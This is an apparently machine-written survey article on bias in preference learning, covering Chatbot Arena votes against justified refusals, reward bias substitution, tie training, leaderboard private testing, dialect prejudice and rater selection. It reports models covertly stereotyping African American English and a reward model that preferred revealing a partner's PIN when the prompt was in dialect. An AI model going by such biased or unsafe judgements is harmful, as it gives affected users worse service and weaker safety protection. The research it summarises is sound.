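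Many of the refusals that Chatbot Arena users voted against were justified. When Movva and colleagues looked at the strongest cases, they found that one response had correctly refused a toxic request, but voters overwhelmingly chose the other, which often contained unsafe material. A reward model trained on these votes picked the right response in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing.

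The team then reversed the votes in up to 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in areas such as maths and following instructions. This was a large gain from a small change to the data, although the model still failed more than half of the safety tests. Reversing votes makes sense only if the developer treats them as evidence rather than as a binding decision.

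### When removing one bias strengthens another

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers might subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues show that this can push the model towards a different spurious feature, a shift they call reward bias substitution.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for an extra sentence and subtracts 0.5 for expressing doubt. The two biases cancel out for an added sentence of doubt, so training doesn't affect how often such sentences appear. Once the developer removes the bonus for length, adding that sentence lowers the score by 0.5 points. At β = 4, this multiplies the odds of including it by exp(−2), or about 0.14, so a model that expressed doubt half the time would now do so only 12% of the time.

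Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar shift when they trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 by reinforcement learning, with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one. As the penalty increased, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the decline.

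Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes. It is less clear that overconfidence caused the drop in accuracy, because shorter answers may also have reduced accuracy by leaving the model less room to reason.

Researchers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of responses and seeing whether the bias has gone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The same corrected reward model can improve one language model and damage another, because the two start out producing different responses.

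One published correction for length cut the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04, averaged over five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four did so more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out the substitution of one bias for another. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select among their responses, and then measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

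### Training on ties

A remedy called tie training can reduce a model's reliance on spurious features that nobody has identified. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive it from a simplified model in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. For each comparison, let q be how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, and s how much longer. While the gaps between scores are small, training gives quality and length the weights w_q and w_s that solve

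E[q²] · w_q + E[qs] · w_s = 2 · E[q]

E[qs] · w_q + E[s²] · w_s = 2 · E[s]

where E is the average over all comparisons. Suppose E[q²] and E[s²] are both 1, E[qs] is 0.5 and E[q] is 0.2. If E[s] is 0.1, the solution is w_q = 0.4 and w_s = 0. Longer responses win more often, but only because they tend to be better, and length gets no weight. If E[s] is 0.2, length predicts the winner beyond what quality explains, and both weights come out at about 0.27. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the averages would stay the same.

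Moya and colleagues prove that a reward model "generically" gives spurious features some weight, even with unlimited data. An important exception, where that weight (w_s) is zero, arises when raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and care only about quality, and the model measures quality perfectly. Real reward models can't do this, so length remains useful to them as a clue to quality.

Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in other ways, and labels one of each pair the "winner" at random. In these pairs q is zero and s averages zero, so they contribute only to E[s²]. If ties make up half of the training data and vary in length as much as the other pairs, the weight on length in the second example falls from 0.27 to 0.11, while the weight on quality rises to 0.34. When the model scores the longer of two tied responses higher, the labels it gets wrong raise its loss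 more than the labels it gets right lower it, so training pushes the two scores together.

The team tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model that recommended hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but in the training data the better hotel also tended to have features such as a larger lobby and more employees. Ordinary DPO reached 92% accuracy on data similar to the training data, but 64% when the team reversed these coincidental patterns. Adding ties kept accuracy at 92% on the similar data and raised it to 87% on the reversed data. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy on reversed data stayed at about 25% when the team increased the ordinary data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

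Some ties help more than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model on the ordinary comparisons and uses it to score a pool of ties. It then trains a new model on the original data plus the ties with the largest score gaps, which are the ones the first model gets most wrong. With 500 ties, this raised accuracy on reversed hotel data to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In a second task, where the number of emojis predicted which response was safe, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The method needs fewer ties, but it requires training an extra model and scoring the whole pool.

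Both papers used planted spurious features, which made ties easy to construct. With ordinary text, someone has to find responses that are equally good. A commenter on the researchers' post about the method, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, asked how tie training could help when the spurious feature is that an answer looks good to a fallible judge. The reply was that tie training can't improve on the best judgement available. But if careful judges identify the ties, it can make a model less sensitive to the surface features that fool hurried judges. The post also suggests that companies could use the ties raters already report, which some companies seem to discard.

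Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarization. Versions of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome avoided this loss. Random labels only dilute the bias in the original comparisons. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead always labels the response with the less favoured style as the winner, and weights these pairs to cancel the average bias. This method requires knowing which style raters favour and has to limit how far training goes.

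### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor writes a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the response they prefer. Developers use the votes to train models as well as to compare them, so a bias among voters can affect both. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and topics popular on the site.

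In August 2024 LMSYS, the organization then running the site, tried to separate style from content. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, to which it added a term for differences in style:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ · difference in style)

Here r_A and r_B are the two models' scores, and γ is the estimated effect of style on votes. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) concluded that style had a strong effect. A later version also adjusted for emojis and positive tone. Its developers caution in Arena's post on sentiment control that a positive tone may accompany better answers, in which case the adjustment would also remove some real merit.

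Movva and colleagues instead reversed the votes against justified refusals. This changed the scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places.

In 2025 a dispute broke out over how companies prepared models for the site. According to a passage Simon Willison quoted on his blog, researchers had submitted an open model called Aya Expanse and noticed that it appeared in fewer comparisons than proprietary models. When they asked why, they learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), reported that these companies could choose which version's score to publish and withhold the others, and that Meta, Google and Amazon had benefited most. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by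 about 100 points, which on the standard rating scale turns an even match into a 64% chance of winning.

Part of this gain is luck. When the researchers submitted identical models to the site, the scores still differed, so picking the highest score overstates how good the model is. If the versions do differ, private testing works like best-of-N selection among whole models, scored by voters. The top-scoring version may be more capable, or it may just have more of the formatting and cheerfulness that voters reward.

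Arena rejected some of the criticism as unsupported by evidence and defended the site's integrity. It said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That is relevant to how often Aya Expanse appeared but not to private testing, because a model can appear in a fair share of comparisons and still get part of its score from being the best of ten versions.

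## Bias about social groups, dialects and politics

Raters may favour a response because of the name signed at the bottom, the dialect it uses or the political opinion it supports. A reward model can learn these preferences just as it can learn a preference for emojis or headings. But language models also learn from text full of similar prejudices, so a model's prejudice may not come from its raters.

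### Portrayal, service and opinion

Social bias means treating or portraying people worse because of the group they belong to. A model shows social bias if, for example, it describes a group's members as lazy, misunderstands questions in their dialect, or answers those questions less helpfully.

A model's answers can also be closer to one group's opinions than to another's, but this isn't always social bias. A model that correctly names the winner of the 2020 US election agrees with some voters and not others, but that doesn't mistreat anyone. Matching one group's opinions does harm when, for instance, a model that moderates posts worldwide applies one region's idea of what is offensive.

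A model can improve in one of these respects and get worse in another. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) studied African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. Larger language models predicted text in the dialect more accurately, which suggests they could serve its speakers better. They also showed less prejudice when asked directly about African Americans. But given only a text in the dialect, they linked its author to negative stereotypes more strongly than smaller models did.

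### Dialect prejudice before and after feedback

To measure this hidden prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues adapted an experiment in which people hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers' characters. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". They put each text into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The paired texts had the same meaning and the prompts never mentioned race, so any difference came from the dialect. The published figures also include unmatched tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect, but the team found similar results for both kinds.

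The tests covered 12 versions of five models, up to GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933, and the models' associations with African American English were more negative than any recorded in those studies. In imaginary trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against dialects or errors couldn't explain the stereotypes.

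To see what human feedback changed, the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor trained with RLHF. The table lists the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans when asked directly, and the five it associated most strongly with people who write in the dialect.

| Test | GPT-3, without feedback | GPT-3.5, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
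| Text in the dialect, race not mentioned | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) rates how favourable these adjectives are on a scale from −2 to 2. The average for direct questions rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for texts in the dialect rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

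Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback obscured the models' racism and left the underlying stereotypes in place. Feedback did widen the gap between the models' direct answers and their associations with the dialect, because the direct answers improved. The researchers also write that models trained with feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but its strength did not differ significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (p = 0.3). This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because GPT-3.5's training included example answers too, as InstructGPT's did.

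The prejudice has persisted in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the dialect versions more negatively, and the gap grew when they rated both versions side by side, as they might when ranking job applicants.

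Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in widened the gap further. This can be consistent with the earlier finding that models speak well of African Americans when asked directly, because here the models were judging labelled pieces of writing rather than a group of people. Developers may have trained models to praise the group without changing how they judge its dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the score the models had first given the standard version. This narrowed the gap on some traits when the models judged tweets separately, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to side-by-side judgements.

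Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base version of Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, to the same model after post-training. When they asked whether the models agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits, post-training cut the rate of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the models had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", a task where random matching would give a rate of 50%, post-training raised the rate from 64.1% to 91.4%.

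The post-trained model tended to treat "black" and "white" in the matching task as colours. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the biased answers fell to 38.5%. They suggest that the model's safeguards work only when it recognizes that race is involved. Consistent with this, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2% when they altered the internal activity of a smaller version so that it represented the two words as races.

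Part of the rise may have a less worrying explanation. A model that reads "black" as a colour might match it with a revolver because many revolvers are black. The dialect tests don't have this ambiguity, so they are better evidence that racial stereotypes survive post-training. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), which compares bias across several kinds of task, cites other work in which alignment suppressed open stereotyping but left the underlying associations intact.

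### How reward models score African American English

A reward model that gives lower scores to a dialect could pass this bias on to every language model trained on its scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from RewardBench, where a reward model should score the better of two responses higher. They translated the prompts and responses into African American English (which they call African American Language), using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

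All 17 models were less accurate on text in the dialect, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, one reward model preferred a refusal when a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the response that gave "1234" when the prompt and responses were in the dialect. If an assistant learns such errors in training, people who write in the dialect get worse service, including weaker safety protection.

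The reward models also scored the translated responses lower than the originals, with moderate to large effect sizes (0.44 to 1.03). But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six reward models scored the dialect lower, nine scored it higher and two showed no significant difference.

The human-written texts came mostly from Twitter, and the reward models scored them without a prompt, although developers train and use these models with prompts. The machine translations fit that format better, but reviewers in an earlier check had rated the naturalness of their respelled words at only about 3 out of 5, so odd spelling may explain some of the lower scores. The evidence that reward models are less reliable on the dialect is stronger than the evidence that they penalize the dialect itself.

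When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models preferred a reply in standard English to one in the dialect. This preference isn't clearly a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

They also found that African American English is rare in the datasets used to train reward models, which could explain part of the lost accuracy. Unprejudiced raters would produce the same problem if they never saw the dialect.

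Similar problems arise with other dialects. Ryan and colleagues found in 2024 that preference training had uneven effects on varieties of English around the world (cited in Mire et al.). In another 2024 study, by Fleisig and colleagues, native speakers of ten English dialects wrote prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models answered some prompts less well because they had trouble understanding the dialect (cited in Kondapally et al.). Language models have also associated more negative traits with certain German dialects than with standard German.

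### Whose opinions reward models favour

Opinion questions have no correct answer, but researchers can measure how closely a reward model's scores match the answers of different groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models this way, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. The questions included 493 from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups.

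The reward model scores every possible answer to a question. The scores are then converted into shares:

share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

If "agree" scores ln 3 higher than "disagree", for example, the shares are 75% and 25%. For answers that form a scale, the match with a group is

match = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

Here N is the number of possible answers, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to have the same distribution as the group's. A perfect match is 1. If a group is evenly divided between "agree" and "disagree", a quarter of the model's answers would have to move one step, so the match is 0.75.

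The reward models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They were also a good match for people earning under $30,000 and those who gave their party as "Other", but a poor match for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

The measure may exaggerate how much these models take sides. A reward model that scored "agree" and "disagree" equally would match an evenly divided group perfectly, but its match with a group that agreed by 90% to 10% would be only 0.6. Groups with strong shared views can therefore rank low even if the model doesn't lean against them. This may explain part of the result for people with more extreme politics.

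Elle also tested whether the reward models favoured stereotypes. In one example from BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. In StereoSet, the model scores three continuations of a sentence. In one example, the first calls an Arab man a pacifist, the second calls him a probable terrorist and the third makes no sense.

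A reward model called UltraRM did well on BBQ but consistently preferred stereotypes on StereoSet, whichever group the sentence was about. A developer who ran only BBQ would have missed this. Another model, LLM-Blender, preferred stereotypes about racial groups in particular. Some others were about as likely to prefer the nonsense sentences, which suggests that they couldn't interpret the sentences well enough to pick out stereotypes. All seven models did worse on BBQ's questions about disability than on its questions about some other groups.

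Prompting did little to change the reward models' opinions. Elle tried three types of prompt that told a model whose views to use: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question with the group filled in as the answer. Most models matched a group's opinions better without the prompt. On StereoSet, prompting made two models more likely to prefer stereotypes and one less likely.

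One likely reason is that a reward model learns which responses raters preferred, not how to speak for different people. A line about the person answering could raise or lower the scores of all the options together, leaving their order unchanged. Elle's results don't test this explanation, but they show that developers can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to correct a reward model's opinions.

Political leaning is especially hard to measure in language models, which often refuse political questions or change their answers when the wording changes. In 2023, Hartmann and colleagues described ChatGPT's orientation as "pro-environmental, left-libertarian". Fulay and colleagues found political bias in reward models in 2024 but did not establish its source. In Elle's later tests, the reward models were largely consistent in which parties' supporters they matched best (a correlation of 0.83).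 However, they also matched people who chose "Other" well, which is hard to interpret as a lean to the left or right. Even a clear lean could come from raters who share one side's politics, developer instructions that favour that side, or a base model that already had the lean before anyone rated its answers.

### Bias that can only come from the ratings

To test whether ratings alone can make a model biased, researchers need to start with a model that doesn't have the bias. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) built such models by training them to sign every response with a first name. The models chose women's and men's names about equally often, and did the same with names associated with Black and white Americans.

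Sixty simulated raters then compared the responses. On average, they favoured women's names and names associated with Black Americans, each by about 1.0 in log-odds. A rater with a bias of exactly 1.0 would choose the response with the favoured name in 73% of comparisons between equally good responses. After ordinary DPO on these ratings, models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters used the favoured names 96–99% of the time. Under the exponential formula, a preference of this size would produce a 96% share at an optimization pressure of about β = 3.2.

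The models started close to balance and the names had nothing to do with quality, so the shift must have come from the ratings. It happened even though a third of the raters leaned towards names associated with white Americans, which shows that a bias shared by most raters is enough to make a model biased. The researchers planted this bias, so the experiment doesn't show that real raters have it. The researchers knew of no public preference dataset that both identified individual raters and included responses marked for race or gender.

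Their mathematics also shows why ordinary ratings can't settle the question. Let g be 1 for a response that carries a certain marker, such as a woman's name, and 0 for one that doesn't. If θ is a rater's bias towards the marker, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) + θ · g(A) − r(B) − θ · g(B))

Suppose two raters have biases of 1.2 and 0.8. Subtracting 1 from both biases and adding 1 to the score of every marked response leaves all the predictions unchanged, but now marked responses really are better and the raters are nearly neutral, with biases of 0.2 and −0.2. Comparisons can therefore show that one rater is more biased than another, but not how biased the raters are as a group, even with more ratings from the same people.

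Ferrara and colleagues therefore leave that decision to the developer. Their version of DPO estimates the raters' bias separately and, by default, keeps the marker about as common as it was before training. This removed 81–95% of the shift. A developer who suspects that the starting model was already biased can set a different target, such as an even split. The method corrects only the markers a developer names. When the team named only one of the two markers, the bias involving the other remained. With real raters, the team could test only length and formatting. The method removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added.

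Instructions could also produce a bias that no rater has. For example, if a company tells raters to reward professional language, they may mark down African American English even if they speak it themselves. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets also lack examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. To separate the effect of instructions from that of the raters, an experiment would have to give similar raters the same responses with different instructions. Neither Hofmann's team nor Ferrara's ran such an experiment.

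### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of the original model's value bias remains after training on ratings. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every token in the vocabulary. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

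Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models, including the versions that had only been pre-trained, showed the same difference.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. With a second dataset, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third model family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strongly, though their training method was designed to preserve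 more of the original model.

Because both reward models learned from the same ratings, the remaining difference must have come from the models they were built on. The experiment can't detect a bias that Llama and Gemma share, since it would produce no difference between them. It also tested broad values in one-word answers, not the treatment of social groups, so it doesn't show that pre-training causes most racial bias in reward models. Ratings did have some effect, since more of them narrowed the gap.

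The base model's leanings can affect the trained assistant in two ways. In the formula π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)), they enter directly through π_base. If developers build the reward model from the same base, the leanings also enter through the score r, and training can then reinforce a bias that no rater expressed. Christian and colleagues point out that holding the assistant close to its starting model wouldn't remove this influence.

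Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, also blame pre-training, but on weaker evidence. They asked four small models from the Llama and Qwen families to judge how hateful, violent, unacceptable or offensive online comments were. They built a profile of each model from the cases where it chose a label no human had given, then compared these profiles with groups of people who had rated offensive comments, divided by age, gender and region.

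Among men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa, 21–22% were in the quarter of people most similar to a model, the lowest share of the ten groups. The highest was 28–29%, among women aged 30–50 from Oceania. The share would be about 25% for a group that was neither especially close to a model nor especially far from it. The young African men were the largest group, so a shortage of African raters doesn't explain the result. Results were almost identical across the four models, and Lai and colleagues argue that models from different companies would produce such similar results only if their pre-training text had the same gaps.

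However, the pattern appeared only when the model profiles came from different datasets than the human ratings. When both came from the same dataset, the results varied between models, and one Llama model was closer than average to the young African men. The profiles also reduce each person or model to three numbers, so the near-identical results may be partly due to the method. All four models had also been instruction-tuned, so the mismatch could have come from either that or pre-training. Running the same test on the base versions of these models would show whether the mismatch existed before post-training.

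## Whose ratings count, and what averaging them does

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant helps American students apply to college. The company trains the assistant on ratings from customers, most of whom come from well-off families and have little use for information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. These customers prefer answers about other things, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Most students gain slightly from this, but those who need the grant may never hear of it.

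The ratings could be narrow in two ways. First, the raters may be unlike the people affected, for instance if 40% of applicants qualify for the grant but only 10% of raters do. The company could correct that by recruiting different raters. Second, averaging could let the majority's ratings outweigh the minority's, which better recruitment would not fix. Even in a perfectly representative pool, 60% of raters would not qualify, and a reward model that gives each answer a single score could still mark down answers that mention the grant.

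### Who the raters have been

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the roughly 40 contractors behind InstructGPT were "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the model or be affected by it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, reports that 53% of the contractors were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, 75% were under 35, and 90% had a university degree. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data rarely showed where contractors disagreed. The prompts came from a narrow group too, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

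Having a small team let OpenAI discuss hard cases with contractors who did the work full-time, but it can also give a few people a great deal of influence. According to *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answered questions by searching the web, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data. OpenAI had already recognized the problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, and reported that its own raters were more likely to be white and American.

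Outsiders know much less about the raters of later models. *Decoding Alignment* found no comparable information for GPT-4, and Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) write in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major developers virtually stopped describing their raters after 2022.

### What wider pools have found

Researchers outside the main product teams have since recruited much broader pools. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant described their background and values, then had up to six conversations with language models. Four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants could choose any topic for some conversations, but others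 had to be about their values or a controversial topic. The pool still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

Participants' disagreements about the 21 models are informative, even though the models are now obsolete. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Topic also mattered, as a model called Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but much less well in open conversation. Some of these shifts may be due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the groups' favourites varied widely among the top ten models.

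They also tested what happens when one group chooses for everyone. They drew 100 people at random, took the model those people rated highest, and measured how well it suited others. In the American sample, the population did worse when only men chose than when a representative group did. When only white people chose, the population did better on average, but people who weren't white did worse.

Even the most popular model fell short of a majority. If American participants had chosen between it and three other models picked at random, they would have chosen it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, so people did share some preferences. The inconsistencies in PRISM's ratings described earlier would also lower the figure, even if everyone had the same taste.

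*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a larger and newer project covering 28 models. In it, 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States talked to two unnamed models at once and then chose between them. Age divided people most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

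Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a model could move several places without people's opinions of it differing much. The researchers also work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells this kind of sampling. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when asked which they preferred overall. Most of their overall choices therefore can't have been based on a difference in those qualities.

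### Preferences that the choices on offer hide

If every reply on offer is secular, even a representative pool of raters can't show that some grieving people want one that draws on their faith. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happens.

The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, three of which the researchers had prepared to reflect different values. Some sets contrasted traditional and religious values with secular ones, and others contrasted economic and physical security with personal autonomy. People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. All 21 language models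 in the study, answering in English, leaned towards secular values and autonomy, and 59% of people leaned further towards traditional values or towards security than any of the models did.

That percentage probably overstates the gap. Each person's position on the two dimensions depended on about 14 prompts in total, so chance spread people out more than it did the models, which answered all the prompts. But chance can't explain why the models all leaned the same way when the average person was near the middle.

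Developers usually collect comparisons by sampling several responses independently. Across the models, a set of four responses sampled this way included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They then fine-tuned models to favour a chosen value, with an AI judge picking the response closest to it. Training on independently sampled responses, even from 21 different models, barely changed the models' behaviour. When the responses were deliberately varied, the trained models beat the originals in around 70–90% of comparisons. Because the AI judge replaced human raters, the experiment isolates the effect of the responses being compared.

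The dataset came from a separate group of 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, who made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much the annotators disagreed. By contrast, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data came from 115 people, with one person per prompt.

### How much a person's group explains

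Quotas for age, sex or ethnicity make a pool more representative only if these characteristics predict ratings, and often they predict little. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined whether people labelled tweets as sexist, and attributed 92% of the variation in labels to differences between the tweets. Men and women gave similar labels. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist, but most tweets were probably so clearly sexist or not sexist that this difference seldom changed the label. The choice of rater may matter more when the task is to compare two competent AI responses, because neither is obviously worse.

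People in the same group also differ from one another. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some studies found demographic information useful without checking whether knowing which rater gave each label would be enough. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites research in which people's past ratings or stated values predicted their judgements better than demographics did. Recruiting by quota is still worthwhile because it can reveal that a model serves some group badly. But a developer who balances the pool and then averages the ratings still loses most of the disagreement.

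### Averaging as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is usually hidden because developers pool everyone's comparisons. The team proved that ordinary reward learning then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others.

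Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Raters prefer A to each alternative by 60 to 40, but B has the highest average, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C, it would rank A first.

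No set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three results. Since A beats B as often as it beats C, B and C would need equal scores, but every rater prefers B to C. The best compromise scores B about 0.31 points above A and predicts that A would win only 42% of their contests. Training then enlarges the error. If the base model gives each response a third of the time, the trained model at β = 4 gives B 77% of the time and A 23%. Without C, a model that starts evenly split between A and B would give A 84% of the time after training.

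*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general result. At the best fit, changing any single score makes the predictions worse, so each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as their actual average win rates. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, comparisons between randomly drawn responses, and a reward model that can give any response any score, conditions that real training only approximates.

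A developer might reasonably prefer B as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. The usual objection, described by Halpern and colleagues, is that Borda tends to favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

C's influence is harder to defend, because whether C appears, and in how many versions, depends on what the language model happened to write. If it had written three versions of C instead of one, B's average win rate would rise to 85% while A's stayed at 60%. Language models produce many such near-duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the learned scores can depend on how many there are.

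Borda also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If more than a third of A's supporters chose C whenever it appeared against B, they would pull B's average below A's. Hired contractors have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users with access to a feedback button might.

A developer could instead record only the majority's choice in each pair, and Halpern and colleagues say many do. Ranking responses by how many pairs they win then puts A first but discards the views of the 40%. Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no ranking agrees with all of them.

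*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) connects these difficulties to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. One condition is that the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates this condition when removing C changes which of A and B ranks higher.

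### How far the result can fall short

A comparison also doesn't record how strongly someone feels. Suppose a paragraph about the Pell Grant takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 students, because they have to read past it, and gives 50 units to each of 20 others. Including it would raise the total benefit by 920 units, but the students would vote against it 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if everyone reliably picks the response they prefer, no method can always rank responses by average benefit from such votes, even with unlimited data. They also warn that counting intensity in full would favour whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

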